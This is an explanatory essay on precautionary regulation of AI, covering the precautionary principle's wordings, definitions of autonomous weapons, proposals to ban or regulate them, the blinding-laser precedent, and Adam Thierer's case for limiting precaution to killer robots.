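# Precautionary Regulation of AI for Catastrophic Risk: Weapons, Military Robots and Civilian Robots

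## Precautionary regulation, autonomous weapons and civilian robots: the basic terms

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. Governments apply it to new medicines, to some chemicals and foods, and in a few cases to weapons. Since about 2012, campaigners, lawyers and some diplomats have called for it to cover weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose and attack targets on their own. Some writers who otherwise dislike precaution now agree, because a failure of such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people and nobody could undo it. Their position raises the question of why governments should not also restrict AI in civilian machines such as delivery robots, which may find their way with much the same cameras and software.

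Part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean. "Precaution" can mean anything from acting without waiting for perfect evidence to imposing an outright ban, and "autonomous weapon" has at least a dozen official definitions.

### Two wordings of the precautionary principle

Such rules rest on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic, identified a precursor in German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and noted versions of the principle in at least fourteen international documents.

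The most familiar version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, it bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does little more than rule out that reason, so a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the possible damage is slight.

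A private gathering went much further in January 1998, when thirty-two scholars, scientists, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The convenor, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), published their joint statement in an announcement, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They also agreed that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

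*A Precautionary Tale* describes a scheme by the philosopher Per Sandin for comparing precautionary wordings on four points: the threat that triggers action, the uncertainty allowed, the action required and how strongly it is commanded. Rio and Wingspread hardly differ on uncertainty, but Wingspread is stricter on the other three. It covers any threat of harm, serious or not, its measures need not be cost-effective, and it calls for action where Rio only rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay. Wingspread also reverses the burden of proof. If a city council applied Rio's wording to delivery robots, it could limit them without waiting for casualty figures, provided it feared serious harm. Under Wingspread's wording, the company would have to make its case before deploying any robots.

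Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, as truisms that are useful against people who demand certainty. He rejects strong versions as "literally paralyzing" because regulation creates risks of its own. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defended the reversed burden of proof but declined to adopt the Wingspread text because, without the word "serious", it would cover trivial dangers. On his account, a weak principle permits governments to regulate under uncertainty, while a strong one makes regulation the default response to a serious threat. A company can overcome that default by showing that the risk is acceptable, even if it is not zero. Much therefore depends on details that neither the Rio nor the Wingspread wording supplies. Turner and Hartzell (2004) complained that the Wingspread version leaves open who pays for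 precaution, what counts as a threat and how much precaution is too much.

Both texts come out of environmental debates. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity. Rio's wording stops a state from pleading uncertainty but does not itself create a duty to act, which they draw from human rights law. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours.

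### From safety margins to bans

Precaution also varies in the tool that a regulator picks up. Sunstein reproduces a list of four forms by another legal scholar, Richard Stewart:

- **Non-preclusion:** uncertainty does not rule out regulation. This is roughly Rio's position.
- **Margin of safety:** regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- **Best available technology:** operators must use the safest technology on offer unless they can show "no appreciable risk".
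- **Prohibition:** the activity may not go ahead at all unless its supporters can show the same.

In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), Stewart called the strong versions on his list "conceptually unsound" and argued that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution.

Two more forms of precautionary regulation matter for weapons and robots. One is a licence, which requires approval before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a new drug before a company may market it, and Sachs counts this as strong precaution already in American law. He contrasts it with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which, at the time he wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. When the evidence is thin, a drug company loses because it cannot sell its product, whereas under the chemical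 rules the public bore the risk.

A moratorium halts an activity for a set time or until some condition is met, while a ban has no such end point. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, records that Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended national moratoria on autonomous weapons until states could hold international discussions. The memorandum cites as a precedent for a ban blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), before armies had started to deploy them. States have since discussed autonomous weapons under the same UN treaty.

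Other rules apply after harm has occurred. Liability lets an injured person sue the maker or operator, and a recall takes a product off the market once a defect shows up. These rules can be used together with precaution. Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration, for example, asks states to develop liability law for environmental damage. Sachs himself thinks liability often suits discrete risks that affect relatively few people, and the risk of a delivery robot knocking somebody over fits that description.

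The argument for acting earlier is that courts can usually only compensate people after they are injured. According to *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski argue that advance regulation lets society collectively shape the design of AI systems and so prevent some injuries altogether. Scherer adds a reason specific to AI. The harm from a system may be hard to limit once developers have built it, but that does not make its development harder to regulate. The opposite default is permissionless innovation, under which companies may develop and sell new technology unless someone shows a serious harm.

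### Degrees of ignorance and degrees of harm

People who call the dangers of AI "uncertain" may mean any of several things. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies of slow regulation, distinguishes three states of knowledge and assigns dates to them.

| State of knowledge | What people know | The agency's example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | Asbestos and lung disease, from 1965 |
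| Uncertainty | The possible outcomes, but no probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 |
| Ignorance | Not even the outcomes | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the ozone layer, before 1974 |

Economists call the middle case Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The dates matter because a hazard can move from one row to another as research advances. Asbestos, the agency's example of risk, was also a case of ignorance before 1959, because nobody had yet recognised that it causes the cancer mesothelioma.

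A factory robot arm is close to a case of risk, because decades of accident reports exist for such machines. An accidental war between two armies' autonomous weapons is a case of Knightian uncertainty, because we can describe it but have no record from which to calculate how often it would happen. For such cases, some decision theorists use rules that need no probabilities, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ignorance is even harder to regulate, because legislators cannot write a rule against an outcome that no one has thought of. The agency suggests addressing ignorance indirectly, through long-term monitoring, attention to warning properties such as a chemical's persistence, and a preference for diverse technologies over a single dominant one.

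Harms also differ in scale. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian does serious and irreversible harm, but the harm is local. Catastrophic harm is on the scale of mass death or the collapse of basic institutions. Existential harm is a narrower category. Druzin and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

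The Rio Declaration's threshold for precaution is "serious or irreversible" damage to the environment. If lawmakers extended that threshold to human safety, it would cover delivery robots as well as weapons, because either can kill someone, and even one death is serious and irreversible. Anyone who wants precaution for weapons alone has to justify it by the scale of the harm or by some other feature of weapons.

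Regulators may also weigh the scale of a disaster separately from its expected deaths. Sunstein says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The expected toll is 100,000 × 1/100,000, or one death, the same as for an accident that is certain to kill one person. A regulator who counts only expected deaths would spend equally on preventing either, while one who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its individual deaths would spend more on preventing the catastrophe.

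### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch and IHRC sort robotic weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

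Weapons with a human "on the loop", supervising and able to override them, are the hardest to classify. An operator who has two seconds to veto each of forty attacks is supervising in name only, so Human Rights Watch and IHRC count a weapon as "fully autonomous" when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The Pentagon uses a broader definition, which DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It covers every weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation, including those an operator can override. Many diplomats and campaigners prefer to ask for "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands an attack and can influence it enough to be responsible for it.

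*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines these weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. China's 2018 definition adds several conditions, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns by itself beyond human expectations. Britain's definition required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and France described weapons that "do not currently exist".

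Taddeo and Blanchard point out that such high thresholds allow a government to renounce weapons that nobody can build while remaining free to develop those it can.

The American definition may also change soon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

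### Other military AI, and civilian robots

Armies also use AI that does not fire weapons. Target-recommendation software sifts intelligence and proposes people or places to strike, and a human then decides. Most definitions do not count it as an autonomous weapon, although a human who approves its suggestions quickly may have little more control than the operator with two seconds to spare. CSIS favours treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as itself a weapon system, which would make it even harder to separate this software from autonomous weapons.

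AI in nuclear warning and command might check radar and satellite data for signs of incoming missiles, or help to pass orders. Even if it never selects a target, a false alarm at the wrong moment could contribute to a nuclear war. The size of the possible disaster therefore does not always depend on how autonomous a weapon is, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover some of the most dangerous military uses of AI.

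All robots have some autonomy, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC observe, so autonomy does not set civilian robots apart either. A factory arm repeats a programmed movement, usually behind a fence, while a self-driving car makes its own decisions at speed among people who never agreed to take part. Humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped, are meant to do many different tasks in warehouses and homes. Drones inspect roofs and carry parcels. They are the clearest example of dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, because the same aircraft can deliver a parcel or a grenade.

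The clearer difference is purpose, since weapons are designed to injure people, while civilian robots injure them through failure or misuse. The Wingspread burden of proof is therefore an odd fit for weapons. A robot maker can try to show that its product is acceptably safe, but no arms manufacturer could show that a missile is harmless. It would have to prove something else, such as that the weapon reliably attacks only lawful targets.

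### "Precautions in attack"

Military lawyers use "precautions" for an older and separate idea from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its main text, Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to take "constant care" to spare civilians. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states the matching rule of customary law, that armed forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* explains that the specific duties fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and that the care expected of them rises with the danger to civilians. Article 58 also gives the defending side a duty to protect civilians under its control.

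These duties govern the conduct of an operation. They do not settle whether a type of weapon should exist, and they do not depend on scientific doubt about what it might do. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a warship in an empty stretch of sea may fully comply with Article 57, whereas a precautionary ban would have prevented the commander from having the weapon at all.

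## The case for precaution over autonomous weapons

In November 2013, when the member states of the CCW were about to decide whether to discuss autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch and IHRC sent the states' delegates a memorandum that gave four reasons for a new treaty. One was the precautionary principle, which they said "applies perfectly to this situation". By their account, the weapons they had in mind did not yet exist, so there were no victims to cite. They could point to several armies pursuing the technology and to a dispute among experts over whether it could ever comply with the law of war.

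### The argument of 2013

Human Rights Watch and IHRC applied the Rio Declaration's wording on precaution to autonomous weapons, setting aside its reference to the environment. They argued that these weapons meet its three conditions: a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty, and a cost-effective way to prevent the harm.

The threat they saw was that the weapons would break two rules. Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians, which in a war without uniforms means judging people's intentions from their behaviour. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians outweighs the military gain, and they doubted that a programmer could turn that judgement into a formula. They called the threat irreversible because nobody is likely to get rid of the technology once armies have developed and used it. It is sounder to apply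 "irreversible" to the spread of the technology than to the deaths it causes, because a principle triggered by irreversible deaths would also cover rifles.

Defenders of the weapons had said that nobody could prove a technical fix impossible. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answered that nobody could prove one would work either. The Rio Declaration alone does not create a duty to act when neither side can prove its case. But Human Rights Watch and IHRC also held that whoever proposes a risky act must prove it harmless, a rule they took from legal commentators and not from Rio. Under that rule, the lack of proof counts against the weapons.

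The memorandum's discussion of cost is its least developed part. It counted the expense of negotiating and enforcing a treaty, which is small compared with the harm of a massacre, and noted that states would save the price of the weapons. It did not count what a ban would give up, although it elsewhere listed the claimed benefits of autonomous weapons, namely fewer soldiers at risk, more accurate and faster attacks, and no fear or anger. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) partly addressed this omission by arguing that remote-controlled weapons already keep soldiers out of danger and can be as precise, and that automatic defences can stop missiles at the necessary speed. These alternatives provide most of the claimed benefits, but they do not replace a weapon that must keep working after it loses contact with its operator. Human Rights Watch treated that ability as a danger in itself,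 because nobody could then override a bad decision.

The case for banning autonomous weapons, rather than imposing a moratorium or licensing them, rests on how armies behave once they own a weapon. The Rio Declaration's wording does not favour a ban over the other two options. Human Rights Watch recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to defend them with the example of a lone military target in an empty desert, and that armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. States that have paid for a weapon are also slow to give it up, especially if their rivals have it.

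The memorandum's best argument is about the harm of waiting for more evidence. Human Rights Watch and IHRC expected engineers to learn how these weapons fail only after the weapons had encountered situations no one had planned for, with civilians nearby. If they were right, people would die while engineers gathered that evidence. The argument is weaker the more engineers can learn from tests before deployment.

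### Three kinds of uncertainty, and the review of new weapons

The international lawyers Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, distinguished three kinds of uncertainty in the debate. People disagree about what autonomy means, do not know when or how the weapons will arrive, and cannot predict how robotic and computer systems will behave in unstructured and rapidly changing surroundings.

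Only the doubt about how autonomous weapons will behave resembles the scientific uncertainty in the Rio Declaration. Diplomats can agree on a definition, and the arrival date will become known in time, but neither would let a commander predict what a machine will do in an unfamiliar street.

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos wanted lawyers to ask first what standards a state must meet when it designs, tests, verifies and authorises an autonomous weapon. They thought that much of the debate was instead about a fantasy weapon that finds, tracks and fires on targets while obeying every rule of war. A lawyer asked about such a weapon can only begin, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true", and the remaining disagreement is about human dignity, on which reasonable people will differ. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos looked for their standards in the principles of international environmental law, and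 argued that states could already consider them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A precautionary reviewer would not approve a weapon merely because nobody had shown that it fails. For instance, if the manufacturer had tested an attack drone only over desert, the reviewer could refuse to approve it for cities.

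Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, proposed classing new autonomous weapons as "ultra-hazardous", a category from environmental law that demands a higher standard of care. States would have to keep monitoring the weapons after reviewing them, because complex systems interact in ways their inventors did not foresee. They would also have to equip the weapons to record commanders' decisions, and refuse to sell them to anyone unable or unwilling to use them lawfully.

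This would make precaution part of an existing procedure, and no rival would have to sign anything. But the procedure is weak. In 2016 Human Rights Watch counted fewer than thirty states known to have a national review process. None had disclosed a review that rejected a weapon, and no outside body checks that states carry out reviews or respect the results. Bhuta himself warned in an interview with Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, that countries rushing to adopt such systems may overlook crucial safeguards.

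### Accountability, conscience and dignity

Several reasons to restrict autonomous weapons would hold even if no catastrophe were possible. One is the accountability gap, which means there may be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful attack. Suppose a weapon fires on a wedding party, though its commander did not order the attack and its programmer did not intend it. A war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no such state of mind. A court can convict a superior who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, but this commander may have had no way to foresee the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a robot. Human Rights Watch and IHRC concede that a commander who recklessly sends out a weapon he knows is dangerous would still be guilty.

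Suing the manufacturer may not help. In 1992 an American appeals court blocked a claim against the makers of Aegis, the air-defence system on the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Saxon, the system's display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which helped mislead the crew. People decided to fire, so the accountability gap is older than autonomous weapons, though autonomy would widen it. The American government eventually compensated Iran. Saxon would make the main contractor pay for damage and let it recover the money from its suppliers. Recovery could take a long time for a weapon like the F-35 fighter, which has more than 1,400 suppliers and 300,000 parts. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation alone does not assign blame.

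Campaigners also rely on the Martens clause, a passage that diplomats first wrote into the opening of an 1899 Hague treaty on the laws of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that a machine without compassion violates the principles of humanity. As evidence of public conscience, they cite a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with a view opposed autonomous weapons. They emphasize that opposition was 73 percent among serving military personnel, but a representative sample of 1,000 can include very few of them.

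Some lawyers treat humanity and conscience as independent legal tests, while others treat them as guides to interpreting existing rules. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that the clause, whether read broadly or narrowly, does not currently inhibit the development or use of autonomous weapons. The clause is more useful as a reason for states to write new law.

A related objection is about dignity. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) condemns weapons that pick out people by proxies such as weight, heat or sound, and so reduce them to data points. *Handle With Care* (2023) adds that weapons could comply perfectly with the laws of war and still kill wrongfully on a massive scale.

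The objections from conscience and dignity have little to do with precaution, because someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide who dies would object whatever its error rate. The objection from accountability depends more on the facts, since if a weapon never made an unlawful attack, there would be no crime for which to hold anyone accountable.

### Unpredictable weapons and escalation

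The case for precaution rests mainly on the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, which matters for small harms as well as catastrophes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains the small-scale problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After someone activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes whatever matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A commander must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That may be feasible if the weapon is active for ten minutes over open sea, but if it is active for a day over a town, the commander would have to consider every vehicle that might drive past.

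In 2013 Human Rights Watch and IHRC objected that a programmer would have to anticipate every scenario. Many current systems learn from data instead, which weakens that objection but makes their behavior harder to explain or predict. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons that keep changing after activation. Such weapons may already be illegal as indiscriminate weapons if the user cannot understand or limit their effects.

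Autonomous weapons could conceivably cause a catastrophe if many of them failed together or met an enemy's. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI-powered weapons. Human Rights Watch described how one malfunction in a swarm could set off a large attack and a response in kind, too fast for people to intervene. It also feared that an arms race would tempt states to field untested weapons.

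Better engineering will not fully remove this uncertainty, because an army can test its own weapon for years but has no access to the enemy's to test how the two interact. Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch told diplomats in 2016 that such interactions would be "totally unpredictable", as Saxon records. An accidental war between such weapons is therefore likely to remain a case of Knightian uncertainty.

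The spread of autonomous weapons could also cause harm on a large scale. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted in an open letter that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare or expensive materials. A ruler who used them against his own people would not have to fear that his troops might refuse to fire.

### From a total ban to two tiers

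The 2013 memorandum demanded an absolute ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Its sponsors and the ICRC now propose prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch makes its proposal with IHRC and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 groups that it helped found, and reports that at least 129 countries support negotiating a binding treaty.

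| Proposal | What states would prohibit | What they would regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2013 | All fully autonomous weapons | Remote-controlled drones fall outside the proposal |
| Human Rights Watch, 2025 | Weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and weapons that target people | All others: operators must understand them and be able to intervene, with limits on area, time and targets |
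| ICRC, 2026 | Weapons too unpredictable to understand or explain, and weapons that target people | All others: limits on targets, duration, scale and area, use only away from civilians, and human supervision |

A total ban would be hard to reconcile with weapons that armies already have. Fleming traces automatic targeting to 1943, when the United States first used a torpedo that homed in on German submarines by sound. The ICRC also counts mines and the rapid-fire guns that protect warships from missiles as autonomous weapons. Most current systems attack objects such as missiles and radars in places without civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC's restrictions would largely make these practices law. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer prefers the term "regulation" to "ban" because he expects any new law to require meaningful human control over force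 rather than outlaw a category of weapon.

Part of the case still rests on strong precaution. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement unless someone has established that their use respects the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the weapons' supporters, much as the Wingspread Statement would.

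The two tiers address the fear of catastrophe less well. The rule against targeting people answers the objection from dignity, but two navies' autonomous weapons could start a war by attacking only ships and radars, and such weapons could remain legal under both proposals. The ICRC's limits on scale and duration would do more to contain such an accident than its ban on anti-personnel weapons.

### The ban on blinding lasers

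Campaigners' favourite precedent is the blinding laser, a weapon that never reached the battlefield. Sweden pressed for a ban, but early discussions made no progress, partly because delegates could not agree on whether anyone would build such lasers. Switzerland joined Sweden's call at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 (Stop Killer Robots, 2014).

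Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* describes what persuaded states to ban blinding lasers. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale. Its public campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Experts also told the richer armies that their monopoly would last twenty or thirty years at most, which helped convince them that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Lawyers still disagreed over whether existing law forbade it, and revulsion of the kind the Martens clause invokes seems to have been decisive. In October 1995 the CCW states adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently.

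The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) reported that no state had ever used one in armed conflict, but she thinks the ban is a bad model. She drew on her own study of past weapons bans and a similar study by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective or replaceable, everyone understands its effects, the rule is clear and narrow, and others can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of the twelve conditions. For example, armies could still use lasers to aim, even if these accidentally blinded someone, and to dazzle an enemy temporarily.

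Crootof found that only one condition, the energy of the campaigners, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons can react faster than any person and work where no person could survive. Some are already in service. Inspectors would struggle to detect a breach because a weapon's autonomy is hidden inside it. She compared autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban.

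Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this criticism. It admitted that autonomous weapons are a broad class that could transform war, and argued that this makes a ban more urgent. But urgency does not make governments willing to agree to a ban, and on that point Crootof's argument is stronger. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's later *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* concedes that no single precedent is a model for these weapons.

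The two-tier proposal fares somewhat better by Crootof's standards. Its prohibition on machines that target people is narrower and lets armies keep their missile defences. It also has a closer precedent in the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, although states agreed to it only after mines had injured a great many civilians. Violations would still be hard to detect, since a software update alone might turn a drone that looks for tanks into one that looks for people.

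The laser ban also differs from the present case in how certain the harm was. States acted before anyone deployed the weapon, but they knew it would blind people. Protocol IV is therefore good evidence that governments can act early, but much weaker evidence that they will act while experts still disagree about the harm.

### Can an environmental principle govern weapons?

The Rio Declaration was about the environment, and a critic can accept precaution there but reject it for weapons on the ground that restraint in war creates a serious danger of its own. An army that gives up a weapon may be defeated by one that kept it, whereas fitting a pollution filter to a factory only costs the owner some money.

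Human Rights Watch and IHRC say that Rio's language can be adapted to other kinds of harm but don't explain why, whereas Saxon gives two reasons. First, the law of war already includes environmental rules. Article 35 of Additional Protocol I forbids methods of warfare that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Second, courts have used the precautionary principle to protect people. In *Tatar v. Romania* (2009), residents complained about a gold mine that used sodium cyanide. The European Court of Human Rights held that the state had to assess the risk and take measures to reduce it, even though nobody had proved that the chemical caused the illness in question.

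These examples show that the principle applies beyond nature conservation, but they do not resolve the worry about rivals, because Romania could regulate its mine without giving a hostile neighbour any advantage. The closest military parallel is a government's control over its own arms makers and its approval of new weapons, which is where Bhuta and Pantazopoulos wanted to apply the principle. A treaty ban requires more, since each state has to give up a weapon that its enemies might secretly keep.

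## The case for precaution only as a narrow exception

Adam Thierer, one of the precautionary principle's most persistent critics, also supports some precaution over autonomous weapons. A senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, he has long argued that permissionless innovation should be the default for new technology. But Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, called the risks of killer robots "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic in nature" and accepted that avoiding them may require some precautionary regulation. He would make few other exceptions, and none for self-driving cars or household robots.

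### Permissionless innovation as the default

Thierer's main argument is that people learn how to make a technology safe by using it. Engineers build a machine, it fails in a way they did not foresee, and they correct the design. A law that keeps the machine off the market until its makers have proved it harmless prevents these failures and therefore the corrections that would follow. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him on planes, trains and automobiles, which were all dangerous at first. He says that strict precaution would have meant banning them, and that only constant trial and error made them safer.

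He also thinks the harm from refusal is easy to overlook, because a patient who would have benefited from a robot that nobody built will never know it, while someone injured by a robot can complain to a regulator. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer borrowed the astronomer Martin Rees's phrase for this, "the hidden cost of saying no". How large this harm is for civilian robots is an empirical question.

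Regulators who write rules in advance may also forbid something harmless and overlook a harm that nobody anticipated, and they seldom go back to correct the mistake. Thierer cited a 2017 survey by the consultants Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 percent of its regulations. He prefers remedies that follow an injury, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) accepted that government still has a role, but he put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance. They must show, by weighing costs and benefits, why experiments with it should stop.

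Most of these arguments work only against a strong form of precaution. Under Thierer's 2016 definition, regulators block an invention until its developers prove that it will not harm anyone or upset "cultural norms", which goes further than the Wingspread text. A weaker rule need not stop anyone from learning. A city could limit delivery robots to walking pace for a year and collect the accident reports while engineers continue to correct their designs. Thierer conceded in *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) that the precautionary principle "is not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest".

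### The criteria, and the concession on killer robots

Thierer wrote in his book that a harm might justify precaution if it is highly probable, tangible (physical, not psychological), immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Such cases could require "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle, and his examples were the limits that governments place on owning uranium and bazookas. By 2022 he had added harms that directly threaten "life and limb".

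Thierer wants these criteria to guard against threat inflation, which means raising more alarm about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. One of his examples is calling social media an "existential" threat. He would reserve that word for threats to human survival, because people who hear it about every new product will stop listening when a danger is real.

His own view of killer robots has changed. In 2016 he mentioned "Terminator-inspired tales of killer robots" only as an example of the dystopian stories that critics of technology tell. In 2022 he wrote that autonomous military technology met his test and that precaution was "the right default" for it. A year later he was more guarded, writing that "some degree" of precautionary regulation "may be required".

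He supported the concession with less analysis than he demands for other people's warnings. He wrote in 2023 that "everyone would agree" that the risks of killer robots are catastrophic, but not everyone does. He cited scholars who think that robotic weapons could save lives through more precise strikes, alongside others who fear that cheap, remote warfare would make wars easier to start. He concluded that nobody can determine the costs and benefits in advance. This is awkward because he wants a "rigorous benefit-cost analysis" before any precaution. If nobody can do that analysis for killer robots, his exception has to rest on how large and how permanent the harm could be, which is close to the campaigners' own argument.

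The regulation he has in mind is also much lighter than theirs. He goes through five controls that Nick Bostrom proposed for dangerous technologies and rejects worldwide surveillance as unworkable and repressive. For killer robots, he sees more merit in three of the others: restricting access to key materials, making would-be attackers more likely to get caught, and assessing risks more carefully. The first two would mainly hinder terrorists and hostile states. None of the three would stop the American military from acquiring an autonomous weapon, whereas the ban that Human Rights Watch and IHRC demanded in 2013 would have.

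### Why the exception stops at weapons

Thierer's first reason for going no further is that the technology in a killer robot is dual-use. Much of the progress comes from civilian products such as self-driving cars and household robots. An exoskeleton that makes a soldier stronger could also help a paralysed person to walk. Restricting research into machine vision to prevent killer robots would also delay the civilian products. He also expects that scientists would avoid useful work if officials were monitoring it.

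This is a good argument against restricting research and components, but it is much weaker against rules about purpose. States could forbid their armies to use weapons that target people and still leave the software in delivery robots unrestricted.

Dual use can even be a reason for more precaution. In 2022 Thierer accepted limits on nuclear and chemical technologies outside the military, because they "can pose grave danger if misused". The same reasoning would apply to a civilian robot if hackers could use it to cause comparable harm. To exempt such robots from precaution, he needs to show that their misuse could not be catastrophic. He mostly asserts this, writing that governments should not treat most innovations like a hand grenade or "a ticking time bomb".

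His second reason is that code is harder to track than hardware. Governments can trace drones to some extent, as they do firearms, but software is intangible, and people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. He therefore expects a ban on killer robots to do little to slow the wider AI race. Uranium and centrifuges are easier to control because they are scarce and have few other uses.

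But the difficulty of tracking software depends on the hardware it needs. A program that lets a small drone recognise a tank may need only a cheap chip, so Thierer's argument is strongest for weapons, where he accepts precaution. The largest AI models need enormous data centres. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), by Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman, cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on building AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Inspectors would find construction on that scale much more easily than a drone's targeting program.

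### Soft law, hotlines and keeping pace with rivals

Thierer proposes soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements, instead of a global regulator. Professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers already write standards for AI. He suggests that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could help audit algorithms and award seals of approval to developers who follow good practice. It would coordinate existing efforts without being a formal regulator.

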